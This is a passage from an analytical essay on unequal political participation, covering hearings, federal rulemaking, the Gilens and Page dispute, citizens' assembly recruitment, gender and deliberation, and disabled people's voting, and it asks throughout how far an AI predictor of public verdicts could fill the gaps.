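An extremely biased politician will put the project in the disfavoured district whatever its residents say, so hearings would be a waste of time. A nearly even-handed politician does best by letting the districts decide, which avoids the delay. Hearings are worth holding only for a politician in between, who is biased but could still change their mind if the disfavoured district turned out to have much more to lose. So in the model, hearings and inequality go together because moderately unequal cities are the ones that hold hearings. If such a city abolished hearings and the politician went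 back to deciding alone, the disfavoured district would get the project more often.

This result is theoretical and assumes that the project always gets built somewhere, which rules out the housing shortage that worries Einstein and her colleagues. Foster and Warren illustrate the model with the histories of Atlanta, New York and Portland, where coalitions that included previously marginalised groups set up neighbourhood bodies after coming to power in the 1960s and 1970s. They also cite Hertting (2024) as evidence that chances to participate can empower the poor, and several studies that found polluting facilities in neighbourhoods already disadvantaged by race and class. The procedure that an older homeowner uses to block apartments may be the same one that a poor neighbourhood uses to block a waste site.

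A predictor could give the politician in this model the same information as a hearing without the delay. It wouldn't help with an extremely biased politician, who ignores the information anyway. In real cities, unlike in the model, opponents who attend a hearing can sometimes stop a project altogether, for example by filing an appeal, which a predictor can't do.

### Who comments on federal rules, and whose words end up in them

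When the US Congress passes a law, federal agencies usually write the detailed rules that put it into effect. They must publish a draft, invite comments from anyone and consider those comments before issuing the final rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006) studied over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 and found that business commenters influenced the final rules and other commenters did not. Business influence grew as businesses submitted a larger share of the comments.

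That left it unclear whether businesses did better because they were richer. In *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024) collected all 264,709 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that re-regulated American finance after the financial crisis. They linked 52,672 of them to 5,869 organisations with known wealth, and looked separately at who commented and who got changes to the rules.

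Commercial banks commented far more than anyone else. About 12% of them commented at least once, compared with 3% of non-profit savings associations, 2% of credit unions and 0.2% of other non-profits. Most charities have no reason to comment on rules about swaps, so comparisons between similar organisations are more informative than that last figure. Banks that commented had, on average, over three times the assets of those that didn't. A commercial bank with about $1 billion in assets had an estimated 29% chance of commenting, against 12% for a savings association of the same size. So both wealth and the prospect of profit seem to matter.

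To measure who got changes to a rule, the researchers counted the words in phrases of ten words or more that appeared in both a comment and the final rule but not in the draft. Wealthier companies scored higher, though the pattern was less clear for non-profits. Organisations with more members did no better. Most of wealthy companies' advantage seemed to come from the quality of their legal and technical writing. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more of the comment's words appearing in the final rule, whereas campaign donations and lobbying spending explained little.

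Shared wording is weak evidence of influence, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge, because the agency and the commenter may both have copied a third document. The count also includes the preamble to the rule, where an agency can repeat a commenter's words without doing what the commenter asked. Occupy the SEC, a consumer advocacy group without great wealth, had one of the highest scores and persuaded the regulator to close an insider-trading loophole. Earlier studies of financial rules disagreed about whether resources helped. The count also misses influence outside written comments. While the Federal Reserve was writing its rule on debit card fees, its officials held individual meetings with several large banks but no small ones.

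If good legal writing is what persuades the agencies, it is less obvious that they are doing anything wrong. Officials are supposed to respond to reasons, and a comment that finds a contradiction between two statutes may deserve more attention than a thousand identical letters. But it is unfair that only some people can afford a lawyer to find it. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest subsidised legal help for poorer organisations, which would fix the problem more directly than a predictor could. A predictor might predict that 70% of people would refuse a rule, but agencies already pay less attention to moral and personal objections from real people than to technical arguments.

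### Whose opinions match national policy

Researchers can see who took part in meetings and rulemaking. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page instead asked whose opinions predicted national policy. Gilens and his assistants found 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether the government made the change within four years. They also recorded which of the most powerful interest groups supported or opposed it.

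On their own, the opinions of middle-income Americans predicted policy fairly well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When Gilens and Page put all the predictors into a single model, that coefficient fell to 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficient for the affluent fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. With the other groups held at neutral, a proposed change had an 18% chance of adoption if 20% of the affluent supported it and a 45% chance if 80% did. For middle-income Americans, the chance stayed at about 30% however many of them supported the change.

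Interest groups also mattered. An average business group had about as much influence as an average mass-membership group. Together, though, business groups had nearly twice the influence of mass-membership groups, mainly because roughly twice as many business groups were active on each issue. This is close to what Olson would have expected. There was no sign that officials anticipated the wishes of people who had not organised, though Truman had hoped they would.

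Gilens and Page call their test tentative. The predictors together explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. Their "affluent" Americans had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, so the data don't directly measure the preferences of the very rich.

These figures weaken the hope that officials would do better if they knew what everybody thought, because they come from opinion polls that had already asked a sample of the whole public. Even when 80% of the public favoured a change, they got it only about 43% of the time. This is partly because a minority can block a law at many points in the political system, and officials may not have seen every poll. But if Gilens and Page are right, a more accurate estimate of the public's verdict would change little unless somebody had to act on it.

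### The dispute over Gilens and Page

It is hard to tell whose wishes become policy, mainly because rich and middle-income Americans usually want the same things. Gilens and Page put the correlation between the two groups' preferences at 0.78 after correcting for measurement error. Without such a correction, it is 0.94. Ordinary Americans therefore often get the policies they want even if nobody listens to them, and estimates of who has influence depend heavily on the cases in which the groups disagree.

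Researchers had already disagreed about how many such cases exist. Soroka and Wlezien had found similar preferences across income groups in survey questions about government spending, and Gilens replied that spending questions understate the differences. Peter Enns then argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that even the disagreements mattered less than they seemed, because affluent people may like a policy more than middle-income people do while both groups still rank it near the top of their lists. He found that on issues where the two groups differed, policy ended up about where it would have been if officials had followed middle-income people and ignored the affluent.

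Gilens objected in his reply, *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, that people who get their way only because someone richer agrees with them will lose if the richer person changes their mind. They are in much the same position as the inhabitants of Birmingham in Whately's defence of the stamp tax. Enns (2015) answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* that the advantage Gilens had found for the affluent came from 5.1% of the policies. Giving the middle the same success rate as the affluent on those policies would have changed about 20 outcomes in more than two decades.

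Both points can be true. Influence matters to people who object to being ruled by others, even kindly. But if Enns is right, people who care mainly about outcomes should expect less from a predictor, because a perfect count of everyone's verdict would often have matched what the affluent wanted.

Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, makes a more technical criticism. To separate the groups, Gilens had looked only at policies where their support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns argues that this produces Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within each part of the data disappears when someone combines the parts. Four invented policies illustrate the problem:

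| Policy | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| C | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| D | 70% | 50% | 30% |

The affluent like A and B more than the poor do, and the poor like C and D more. Within each pair, 20 points more support among the poor goes with a 10-point higher chance of becoming law. Combining the pairs removes this relationship, and the average chance is 30% whether support among the poor is 30%, 50% or 70%. The chance still rises with support among the affluent, from 20% to 30% to 40%. An analyst who saw only the combined figures would conclude that officials ignore the poor.

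But that conclusion could be correct. The same four rows would appear if officials followed the affluent alone, because within each pair the opinions of the poor rise and fall with those of the affluent. So the paradox undercuts a proof that the poor have no influence, but doesn't show that they have some. Enns accepts this, saying that Gilens's data can't settle whether officials respond more to one income group than another, and that failing to find a difference is no evidence of equality. He does find that policy follows the opinion of the public as a whole, even after accounting for business and mass-membership groups.

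Enns also aims his demonstration at Gilens's earlier work on preference gaps. The model in the 2014 article used all 1,779 issues, though Enns argues that other common methods can be just as misleading.

In the real data, even among policies with the same support from the affluent, those that the affluent wanted more than the poor did were more likely to become law. The statistician Andrew Gelman discussed this with Enns on his blog, in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated to the desires…"?* (2026), and thought it sounded close to the usual view that the rich have more say. Enns replied that officials have no such detailed figures and would hardly base decisions on the difference between two groups, so something else must explain it. They agreed that surveying people at the 90th percentile reveals little about billionaires. Gelman still found it hard to believe that influence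 doesn't rise a lot between the 90th percentile and the top.

Studies from other countries have not settled the matter. Enns notes that researchers who copy Gilens's method, such as Schakel in the Netherlands and Mathisen in Norway, consistently find large advantages for the affluent, but he thinks the method produces them. He counts Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) among the researchers who found that policy responds similarly to different income groups. He also cites Elkjær and Iversen (2020) among studies in which the pattern varies and policy sometimes follows the middle or even the poor.

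Real votes avoid some of the problems with polls. Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013) compared California legislators' votes on 77 issues with how residents of rich and poor neighbourhoods had voted on the same proposals. They did not find that people with lower incomes were less well represented. A reader of Gelman's blog suggested a similar study in Switzerland, where voters can overturn laws passed by parliament. If poorer voters were more often in favour of overturning a law, parliament was probably leaning towards the rich. But the comparison would cover only people who voted, and poorer residents who stayed at home might have disagreed with them.

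## Random invitation and group discussion: studies of assemblies and small groups

A citizens' assembly is harder for an AI prediction to improve on than a housing hearing, where most people come to object. The assembly's organisers invite people at random, choose a panel that matches the population on several traits, give every member the same information and run the discussion. The more of the participation gap an assembly can close, the less an AI prediction can add.

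### From letters to a panel

Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition*, break recruitment into three steps (sortition means choosing decision-makers by lot):

1. The organisers write to a large random sample of the population.
2. Recipients who are willing to serve join a pool of volunteers and give details such as their age and education.
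3. The organisers draw the panel from the pool at random, within quotas that keep each group's share of the seats close to its share of the population.

If everyone accepted their invitation, a plain lottery would give each person the same chance of a seat. But practitioners told Flanigan and colleagues that only 2 to 5% of people agree to take part. The rate was about 1.7% for two assemblies recruited by the Sortition Foundation, a British non-profit. Gill and Lord, in *Diversity, inclusion and intersectionality*, report that it got 344 volunteers from 20,000 letters for a national assembly on democracy, and 253 from 15,000 for one on the arts in Coventry.

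Other reported acceptance rates are much higher. An article in The Conversation cites a 2017 study in which acceptance averaged 15% across countries and types of assembly, from 4% for the largest and most demanding to 30% in a couple of exceptional cases. In *Reflections on the representativeness of citizens' assemblies*, Paolo Spada and Tiago Peixoto report a rate of 23.1% for a 2017 British assembly on Brexit, where 1,155 of the 5,000 people contacted were willing to join. Even there, more than three quarters of those contacted did not agree. People are more willing to give up one weekend than several months of weekends, and a controversial topic raises acceptance. The rates also aren't directly comparable, because the Sortition Foundation writes to addresses and the Brexit figure is a share of people contacted.

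That matters mainly because the people who say yes are much better educated than the rest. In the national pool, the share with a higher-education qualification was about 2.2 times the share in the 2011 census. The share with no qualifications, or only the most basic, was about 0.31 times the census figure, and among non-white volunteers it was 0.16 times. The Coventry pool was similarly skewed towards the educated. Its shortage of less educated people was no worse among non-white volunteers, though no volunteer was both black and without qualifications. Gill and Lord warn that two pools are too few to settle how education and ethnicity interact.

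Separate quotas on education and ethnicity correct a panel's overall mix on each, but not the mix of education within each ethnic group. A panel could meet both quotas even if all its black members were graduates. It could then misstate what black people in general think, which is a content error, though a milder one than a simulator's because the panel's members speak for themselves.

### Bias on a trait that nobody measured

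Combinations of known traits are the easier part of the problem. Suppose a population is split evenly among younger graduates, older graduates, younger non-graduates and older non-graduates. In each group, half the people are confident that their efforts make a difference and half are resigned. Confident people are three times as likely to volunteer. Among graduates, 9% of the confident and 3% of the resigned volunteer, compared with 3% and 1% among non-graduates. The organisers send 8,000 letters and want a panel of 80, with 20 seats for each group.

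| Group | Letters | Confident volunteers | Resigned volunteers | Confident members | Resigned members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger graduates | 2,000 | 90 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Older graduates | 2,000 | 90 | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Younger non-graduates | 2,000 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Older non-graduates | 2,000 | 30 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Total | 8,000 | 240 | 80 | 60 | 20 |

The quotas correct the over-representation of graduates, who make up three quarters of the volunteers but half of both the panel and the population. They don't correct the under-representation of resigned people, because confident volunteers outnumber resigned ones three to one in every group that the organisers draw from. If 30% of confident people and 80% of resigned people would refuse the life-extension treatment, then 55% of the population would refuse it, but only 34 of the 80 panel members (42.5%) would. The treatment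 would therefore win approval from a panel that the organisers could truthfully report as matching the population exactly on age and education.

Flanigan and colleagues have a better way to fill the seats, an algorithm that makes a volunteer's chance of selection proportional to 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that the person would volunteer if invited. In the example, a resigned graduate who volunteers (*q* = 3%) would be three times as likely to get a seat as a confident one (*q* = 9%), and the panel would on average be half confident and half resigned. The method also protects the representation of combined groups, such as young women or black people without qualifications, which separate quotas miss.

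Nobody observes *q*, so Flanigan and colleagues estimate it by comparing the volunteers with people who answered a public survey. They can therefore use only traits that both sources record. An organiser who had never measured confidence would give every graduate the average *q* of 6%, and confident people would still make up three quarters of the panel. The method also assumes that everyone has some chance of volunteering, so it cannot seat people who would never reply to an official letter.

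Bechtold, Gangl and colleagues found a gap of this kind in *Representative Personalities?*. In autumn 2023, Austria held nine one-day assemblies, one in each province, on how to handle future crises after the pandemic. The researchers measured members' *locus of control*, which is how far people believe that their own actions, rather than luck or other people, decide what happens to them. On a five-point scale, 316 participants averaged 3.95, and 2,603 people in a comparison survey averaged 3.50. They differed by nearly two thirds of a standard deviation, which is large for a trait that organisers don't set quotas for.

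Some of the gap may come from the comparison itself. The survey targeted people aged 18 to 59, whereas the invitations went to people up to 89, and older participants scored somewhat higher, though not by enough to account for the whole gap. Participants also filled in the questionnaire on the day of the event, having just accepted an invitation to advise the government, and may have felt more in control than usual. The bias matters only if people who feel less in control would reach different verdicts, which this draft paper doesn't examine.

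Leike's simulated citizens would inherit any such bias, because they would learn from the same sort of volunteers. Ordinary surveys take ten minutes rather than a whole day, so they probably reach more resigned people, but they record only what people think before deliberating. Informed opinion is hardest to observe among people who won't come to an assembly, and the builder would have to guess how discussion would change their minds.

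### Whether organisers should call assemblies representative

In 2024 Irish voters rejected proposals that had come out of a citizens' assembly, and critics asked whether its members had been typical of the country. Bechtold and colleagues cite the episode as a warning. The vote alone doesn't show that the recruitment was biased, because assembly members hear evidence that most voters don't. An assembly meant to find informed opinion should sometimes disagree with the electorate, so a rejected proposal could have come from either a biased panel or a well-informed one.

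Spada and Peixoto think organisers should stop describing their panels as representative. Most panels have around 70 members or fewer, and even a perfectly random sample of 70 people would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way on a yes-or-no question. Quotas help only partly, because covering every combination of traits would take far more people. If ethnicity, age, income and location each had five categories and gender had two, a panel would need at least 1,250 members to include one person from each combination. No country has a complete list of residents to draw from. Members also influence one another, so a slightly different panel might have reached a completely different conclusion, and a survey's margin of error does not account for this.

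A predictor therefore has an advantage in sample size, because simulating 1,250 combinations takes little more computation than simulating 70. But an assembly's small size is less worrying than self-selection. The random error from a small sample favours no particular group and shrinks if a government holds several assemblies on the same question, whereas self-selection biases every assembly in the same direction.

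Practitioners reply that assemblies attract a far more varied group than an ordinary consultation does. Spada and Peixoto agree, but doubt that random invitation explains the difference. Assemblies may spend tens of thousands of dollars on recruitment and often pay their members, and an open meeting with the same budget might do as well. The only study they know of that compared random with open invitation in similar processes found little difference in who came. One study is weak evidence, but supporters of random invitation would need better evidence than a comparison between a well-funded assembly and a barely advertised open meeting. Spada and Peixoto continue the argument with Kyle Redman, who designs and runs such panels, in *How representative is it really?* (2023).

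The Conversation's article instead argues that a panel doesn't need to match the population. On this view, assemblies are egalitarian because everyone gets the same information and a facilitator stops a few people from taking over. Groups such as the homeless or the chronically ill may need far more seats than their numbers would give them, because one member in a room of 70 is easy to ignore. The article quotes Anne Phillips, and its argument is close to her case for presence.

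This is a good argument for making sure homeless people are heard, but if they held 10% of the seats, a simple vote of the panel would no longer estimate the public's informed verdict. The organisers could give each homeless member's vote less weight in the final count, though this might be awkward to explain to those members. Many assemblies could avoid the problem by publishing their reasons and disagreements and leaving the vote to a referendum or a parliament.

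Another reason Spada and Peixoto give for keeping random selection is that it makes a process harder to capture. Early in his presidency, Barack Obama invited Americans to submit questions online and vote on them. Seven of the ten most popular questions about the budget concerned legalising marijuana, after a campaign by the pro-legalisation group NORML. A lottery would have given the campaigners places roughly in proportion to their share of the population. Spada and Peixoto now want organisers to base an assembly's legitimacy on preventing such domination, which it can do even if its members are more confident and better educated than average. Random selection directly addresses Olson's problem of the organised few, and it doesn't need a model of anybody's opinions.

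### Who speaks in a small group

People who attend a discussion may still not speak. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, put 470 Americans into 94 groups of five. They asked each group to choose a fair rule for sharing the money its members would later earn by doing a task. The rule also had to be one that could apply to society at large. The researchers randomly assigned the number of women in each group and whether the group would decide by majority or unanimously. Nobody chaired the discussions, which lasted 25 minutes on average. The researchers recorded each participant on a separate audio track so they could time everyone's speech.

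If all five members spoke equally, each would take up 20% of the conversation. These are the average shares in the mixed groups:

| Women in the group | Majority rule: each woman | Majority rule: each man | Unanimity: each woman | Unanimity: each man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0% | 21.8% | 17.9% | 20.5% |
| 2 | 16.6% | 22.2% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 25.5% | 17.3% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% |

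Under majority rule, a lone woman spoke 60% as much as the average man in her group. Requiring unanimity shrank that gap enough that it could be due to chance, probably because the group could not decide without her. But unanimity helped outnumbered men just as much. A lone man among four women did 29% of the talking, so under this rule women fared worse relative to men as the number of women rose. Under majority rule, the gap disappeared only when women held four of the five seats. The researchers had expected three to be enough and suspect that the result for groups with three women is noise. That is plausible, because each combination of decision rule and gender mix was tested in only six to ten groups.

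Women still spoke less than men after the researchers allowed for differing views about redistribution and for whether someone else had already made their points. The gap also affected people's standing in the group. After the discussion, each member privately named the most influential person, and people who had talked more got more votes. Nearly 70% of the women got none. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant (2014), in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, trace part of this to interruptions. When women were few and the group decided by majority rule, the interruptions they met while speaking were more negative than positive, and both they and others then saw them as less influential.

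An assembly that matches the population will be about half women, so a table of five will typically have two or three women (the second and third rows). At such tables, under majority rule, women spoke 75% and 64% as much as men. An assembly could therefore close the gap in attendance and still have a large gap in speech. The experiments don't show whether ethnic minorities would do better or worse, because all the participants were white. An essay on the experiments published by the SSRC, an American research council, says that other kinds of inequality still need study. A group that makes up a tenth of the population also can't have four of the five seats at every table.

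### Why Deliberative Polls look better

The results from Deliberative Polls are far more encouraging. James Fishkin designed these polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue in small groups and question experts. *Deliberative Distortions?* (Luskin, Sood and colleagues, 2022) examined 21 of them, counting each group's discussion of each issue as a separate case, for a total of 2,601 cases.

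Luskin and colleagues looked for *domination*, which they define as movement of a group's average opinion towards the opinion its advantaged members started with. Suppose support for a policy is measured from 0 to 1 in a group with equal numbers of men and women. If the men start at 0.6 and the women at 0.4, the group's average is 0.5. A move to 0.55 would count as domination by men, and a move to 0.45 would be the opposite. They did the same for education and income. They found no routine or strong domination, and the data showed a slight pattern in the opposite direction.

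Fishkin co-wrote the paper, so he was assessing his own invention, but the measure is simple and the number of cases is large. The finding conflicts less directly with Karpowitz and colleagues than it seems to, because they measured speech and reputation, whereas Luskin and colleagues measured changes of opinion. People may talk too much without persuading anyone. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links opinion change after deliberation to the uptake of well-reasoned arguments, which would also limit how much a talkative person can sway others with poor ones.

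The events also differed. A Deliberative Poll has trained moderators, who can invite quiet people to speak. Its briefing materials contain arguments for each side, so a point can reach the group even if the person most likely to make it says nothing. Participants give their final opinions in a private questionnaire and don't have to agree on anything, so they have less to gain from wearing others down. Karpowitz's groups had a secret ballot, but they had no moderator or expert panel and were deciding about their own pay.

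The polls used all these features together, so Luskin and colleagues can't say which of them explains the better result. Their measure could also miss some harm. If men and women start with nearly the same average opinion, there is little for domination to change. And if the women in a group never got to give an unusual reason for their view, the average might not move, and the case would not count as domination. Still, the study weakens Lynn Sanders's complaint about deference to high-status speakers, at least for discussions run this carefully. A defender of prediction can use her complaint more easily against juries and town meetings than against a Deliberative Poll.

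### Which repairs have worked

Some of the proposed repairs have good evidence behind them, and the most popular ones have surprisingly little.

Bechtold and colleagues tested the wording of invitation letters on 14,999 Austrians. The usual letter asked for ideas and solutions. Another version stressed that personal perspectives mattered, including those of people who are not often heard, and it raised the odds of acceptance by a little under a fifth. Its participants scored about 0.13 points lower on locus of control than those who got the usual letter. That is a decent effect for a change that costs nothing, but it closes only part of a 0.45-point gap. The researchers had also hoped the new version would appeal most to people who had not finished upper secondary school, but they saw no sign that it did.

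*Oversampling.* The Sortition Foundation sends 80% of its letters to random addresses and the other 20% to addresses in the most deprived 30% of areas. In the national pool, this brought the mix of areas almost exactly into line with the population. It did not fix the imbalance in education, because more than half of the volunteers from deprived areas had a higher-education qualification. Gill and Lord compare this with about 5% for such areas, but they got that figure by ranking neighbourhoods, not individuals, so it exaggerates the difference. The figure for all adults in England and Wales, 27%, is a safer comparison and still leaves a big gap. Stratifying directly by education would work better. The Foundation has also started to look into knocking on doors.

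Organisers often recommend offering payment and childcare, but none of these studies isolates the effect of childcare, and there is little evidence on payment. Bechtold and colleagues put the effect of earlier American offers, which included substantial payments and discussions with members of Congress, at around 14%, and note that such offers might attract a different sort of person. A higher response makes participation more equal only if it rises most among the people who are missing. Moving the Boston housing meetings online hardly narrowed their gaps in participation, though childcare might do more for an assembly that lasts a whole weekend. An organiser could test this cheaply by offering childcare in a random half of the invitation letters and comparing who replies.

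The Deliberative Polls suggest that a well-run discussion can prevent domination, but they don't show how much of this effect is due to the moderators. A proper test would assign moderators to some groups and not others while keeping the briefing materials and the voting the same.

The firmest evidence is on decision rules and separate groups, and it comes from the experiment by Karpowitz and colleagues. Requiring a unanimous decision helps women who are outnumbered, but it can also press a minority to give in at the end. The Conversation's article says that pressure to agree seems to have hampered France's citizens' convention on climate, and it recommends letting a minority publish its own report. In the experiment, women also talked for longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority. An assembly could therefore let members of a minority meet separately first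 and then bring their points to everyone, although the experiment didn't test whether the others would listen.

Spada and Peixoto would start with a known failure rather than a general promise to represent everybody. If planning meetings repeatedly draw too few renters, they would have the city reserve seats for renters and pay them to come. This approach suits the Boston hearings well, but it depends on someone noticing who is missing. Property records make that easy with renters, but it is much harder with people who stay away because they think nothing they say will matter.

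## Disabled people: legal exclusion, access and the record of proxies

Payment might bring missing renters to a meeting, but it doesn't remove other barriers that may exclude disabled people. The law may deny them a vote. They may be unable to use the procedure, because the ballot is in small print or the hearing is up a flight of stairs. Or nobody in the room may understand how they communicate. An AI prediction could include their views despite these barriers, but only if it is accurate, and relatives, doctors and language models have often been wrong about what disabled people think.

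### Losing the vote along with control of money

In some countries, a court that places an adult under guardianship also takes away their right to vote, without asking anything about politics. Alajos Kiss, a Hungarian with manic depression, was placed under partial guardianship in 2005. The court noted that he looked after himself adequately but sometimes wasted money and was occasionally aggressive. The next year he found his name missing from the electoral register, because Hungary's constitution barred everyone under guardianship from voting.

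In *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the ban. The court accepted that a country may want voters who can judge the consequences of their choices, but the ban had taken the vote from 0.75% of Hungarians of voting age without a judge considering each person's ability to vote. Hungary dropped the automatic ban in a new constitution that took effect in 2012, according to the Council of Europe's *Alajos Kiss v. Hungary*.

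Denmark won a similar case. Its courts had declared Tomas Strøbye and Martin Rosenlind legally incompetent, so neither could vote in the 2015 general election. Rosenlind had asked for a guardian because he struggled with money, and a judge took away his legal capacity so that he couldn't run up more debt. He worked on a reception desk and followed the news every morning and evening. In *Strøbye and Rosenlind v. Denmark* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation. It stressed that parliament had reviewed the rule repeatedly and that the rule affected only 0.046% of Danes of voting age. Both men can now vote because Denmark changed its law in 2019.

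Quinn (2021), the UN's special rapporteur on disability rights, called the ruling a "major, but hopefully temporary, disappointment". The Court's Grand Chamber then rejected an appeal (Šveřepa, *Voter suppression?*). But in *Anatoliy Marinov v. Bulgaria* (2022), the Court again ruled against an automatic ban on people under partial guardianship. So the Danish ruling seems to allow only narrow bans on people whom a judge has found fully incompetent.

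The 0.046% figure shows that the ban could hardly have changed an election result, but it has no bearing on whether Rosenlind had standing. A predictor could likewise add the missing verdicts of about 1,850 Danes without noticeably changing the total, and that would have no bearing on their standing either.

In a statement that his mother read to a Danish court, Strøbye said that for years he had had to share a single vote with her, his guardian, though they had not always agreed on politics. He found it humiliating not to cast his own vote, and a model that predicted his politics better than his mother did would have fixed the disagreement without changing that.

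### Turnout among people who may vote

Far more disabled people have the right to vote but don't use it. The best recent US figures come from *Vote-By-Mail Regimes and the Disability Turnout Gap* (McCarthy, Tanigawa-Lau and colleagues, 2026), a working paper by researchers at Stanford and the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for voting access. They surveyed 29,431 adults and checked official records to see whether each had voted in 2024. Among people with at least one of six difficulties that the US census asks about, 55.7% had voted, compared with 63% of everyone else.

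That gap of 7.3 percentage points is larger than the 4.9 points in the census's own survey, which takes people's word for whether they voted. Disabled people in the new survey were more likely than others to say they had voted when they hadn't. The averages also hide big differences between disabilities:

| Difficulty | Voted, according to records | Said they voted |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | 44.7% | 57.8% |
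| Concentrating, remembering or deciding | 48.1% | 58.5% |
| Doing errands alone | 49.1% | 60.5% |
| Dressing or bathing | 55.2% | 67.2% |
| Walking or climbing stairs | 63.9% | 72.4% |
| Hearing | 64.1% | 75.7% |

People who have trouble walking or hearing vote at slightly higher rates than people who don't, but only because they tend to be older.

The self-reported turnout gap may have been shrinking. Douglas Kruse, who studies disability and voting at Rutgers University, told The Daily Targum (2024) that it was 6.3 points in 2016 and 5.7 in 2020. *Disability and Voting Accessibility in the 2022 Elections* (Schur, Kruse and Ameri, 2023) reports that the midterm gap fell from 4.8 points in 2018 to 1.5 in 2022. Self-reports understate the gap, so the true figures were probably higher.

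Practical barriers explain at least some of the turnout gap. Fewer than 20% of people without disabilities had any problem while voting, most often a long line. Among people with disabilities, the share ranged from 29% to 45% depending on the type of disability, and was highest for people who have trouble seeing. McCarthy and colleagues found much smaller turnout gaps in states that mail a ballot to every registered voter. Those states differ from the others in many ways, so this doesn't prove that mailing ballots narrowed the gap. But an earlier analysis by Schur and Kruse also found that turnout rose more among disabled people than among others in states that switched to mailing every voter a ballot. Travel probably matters more for disabled voters than it did for the people who missed the Boston housing meetings, because someone who can't run errands alone will have trouble getting to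 the polls.

People who have trouble seeing or hearing were among the least likely to say that automatic mail ballots would help them. Some disabled people may abstain because they feel that society doesn't take their needs seriously, and no change to the ballot would fix that.

These figures leave a predictor little room for error. Taken at face value, they imply that people with one of the six difficulties make up 31.2% of adults and 28.6% of voters. Suppose 80% of them would refuse the life-extension treatment, compared with 40% of everyone else. Then 52.5% of all adults and 51.4% of voters would refuse it. A predictor that was right about everyone else would be further from the view of all adults than the election if it misjudged this group by more than about 3 points. In the earlier example, where the participation gap was much wider, that threshold was 26 points.

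Even the correct weight for disabled people is uncertain. The census's voting survey classes 12.3% of people as disabled. McCarthy and colleagues asked the same six questions and got 31.2%, and 62.8% answered yes to at least one of their full list of 24 questions. Anyone building a predictor would have to decide who counts as disabled before they could weight disabled people correctly.

### Support before interpretation

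The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities promises disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity means holding rights and being able to exercise them. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the CRPD Committee, which monitors the convention, explains how it reads that promise. In its view, poor decision-making skills never justify taking away a person's legal capacity, including the right to vote. Governments should replace *substitute decision-making*, in which somebody else decides, with *supported decision-making*, in which the person decides with help. The committee's rule works in this order:

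1. Offer the person support that they can choose or refuse. It could be a trusted friend, plain language, an interpreter or help with writing down their wishes in advance.
2. If significant efforts still fail to establish what the person wants, act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences".
3. Do not fall back on what others think is in an adult's best interests.

This rule gives no reason to use a predictor for most disabled people who miss a hearing. A blind woman may have stayed at home because the city published its plans as scanned images that her screen reader couldn't read. She can state her verdict on the life-extension treatment as well as anyone once the city sends her a readable file. Someone with an intellectual disability might need several conversations with a person they trust. Those conversations cost more than a prediction, but the committee doesn't let governments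 refuse support with decisions because of its cost.

A man who doesn't speak, but whose sister understands his gestures, also comes under the first step. The committee says communication "understood by very few people" must not be a barrier to support. An AI system that had learned his gestures from his sister could interpret them for strangers. This would be support if the system could convey an answer nobody expected, but prediction if it filled in whatever someone like him would probably say.

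The rule leaves room for a prediction only when all such efforts fail. The prediction would have to concern this person's wishes, so their past choices and reactions should count for much more than statistics about people with the same diagnosis. It should also keep their mistakes, because the committee defends a right to make them, though a builder who aims at informed opinion would be tempted to correct them. The committee never suggests that anyone may cast a person's vote based on an interpretation of their wishes. On voting, it mentions only support for the person's own choice and a secret ballot, and ballot secrecy is hard to reconcile with a database of everyone's predicted verdicts.

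The CRPD Committee made the rule even stricter in 2018 by correcting one word. Its 2014 text defined substitute decision-making by three features joined with "and", one of which was that the decision rests on the person's supposed best interests. A predictor that faithfully estimated people's own wishes therefore seemed to fall outside the definition. The correction changed "and" to "or", so it is now enough that someone else can appoint the decision-maker against the person's will. A government that used a predictor to settle what a disabled person had decided, without that person's agreement, would probably be practising substitute decision-making even if every prediction was right.

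Many governments don't follow the comment, which is guidance rather than binding law. In the Danish case, the European Court compared the committee's criticism of Denmark with a more permissive opinion from another European body and found no common standard. The committee has not softened its position, and in 2025 it told North Korea to abolish guardianship (International Disability Alliance, 2025). Critics worry that some people would lose their homes to swindlers if nobody could step in. That objection is serious for decisions about someone's own money but much weaker for a verdict on public policy, where one person's mistake is one vote among millions.

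### How often relatives guess right

The best evidence on how well people predict one another's decisions comes from medicine. When a patient can't communicate, doctors often ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said whether they would want a treatment in an imagined situation and their surrogates guessed their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than others, nor were those who had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

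Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time, so 68% is unimpressive for people who may have known the patient for decades. But the situations were hypothetical, and the patients may have been unsure what they wanted. Predicting a verdict on public policy could be easier or harder than predicting a patient's choice about a ventilator.

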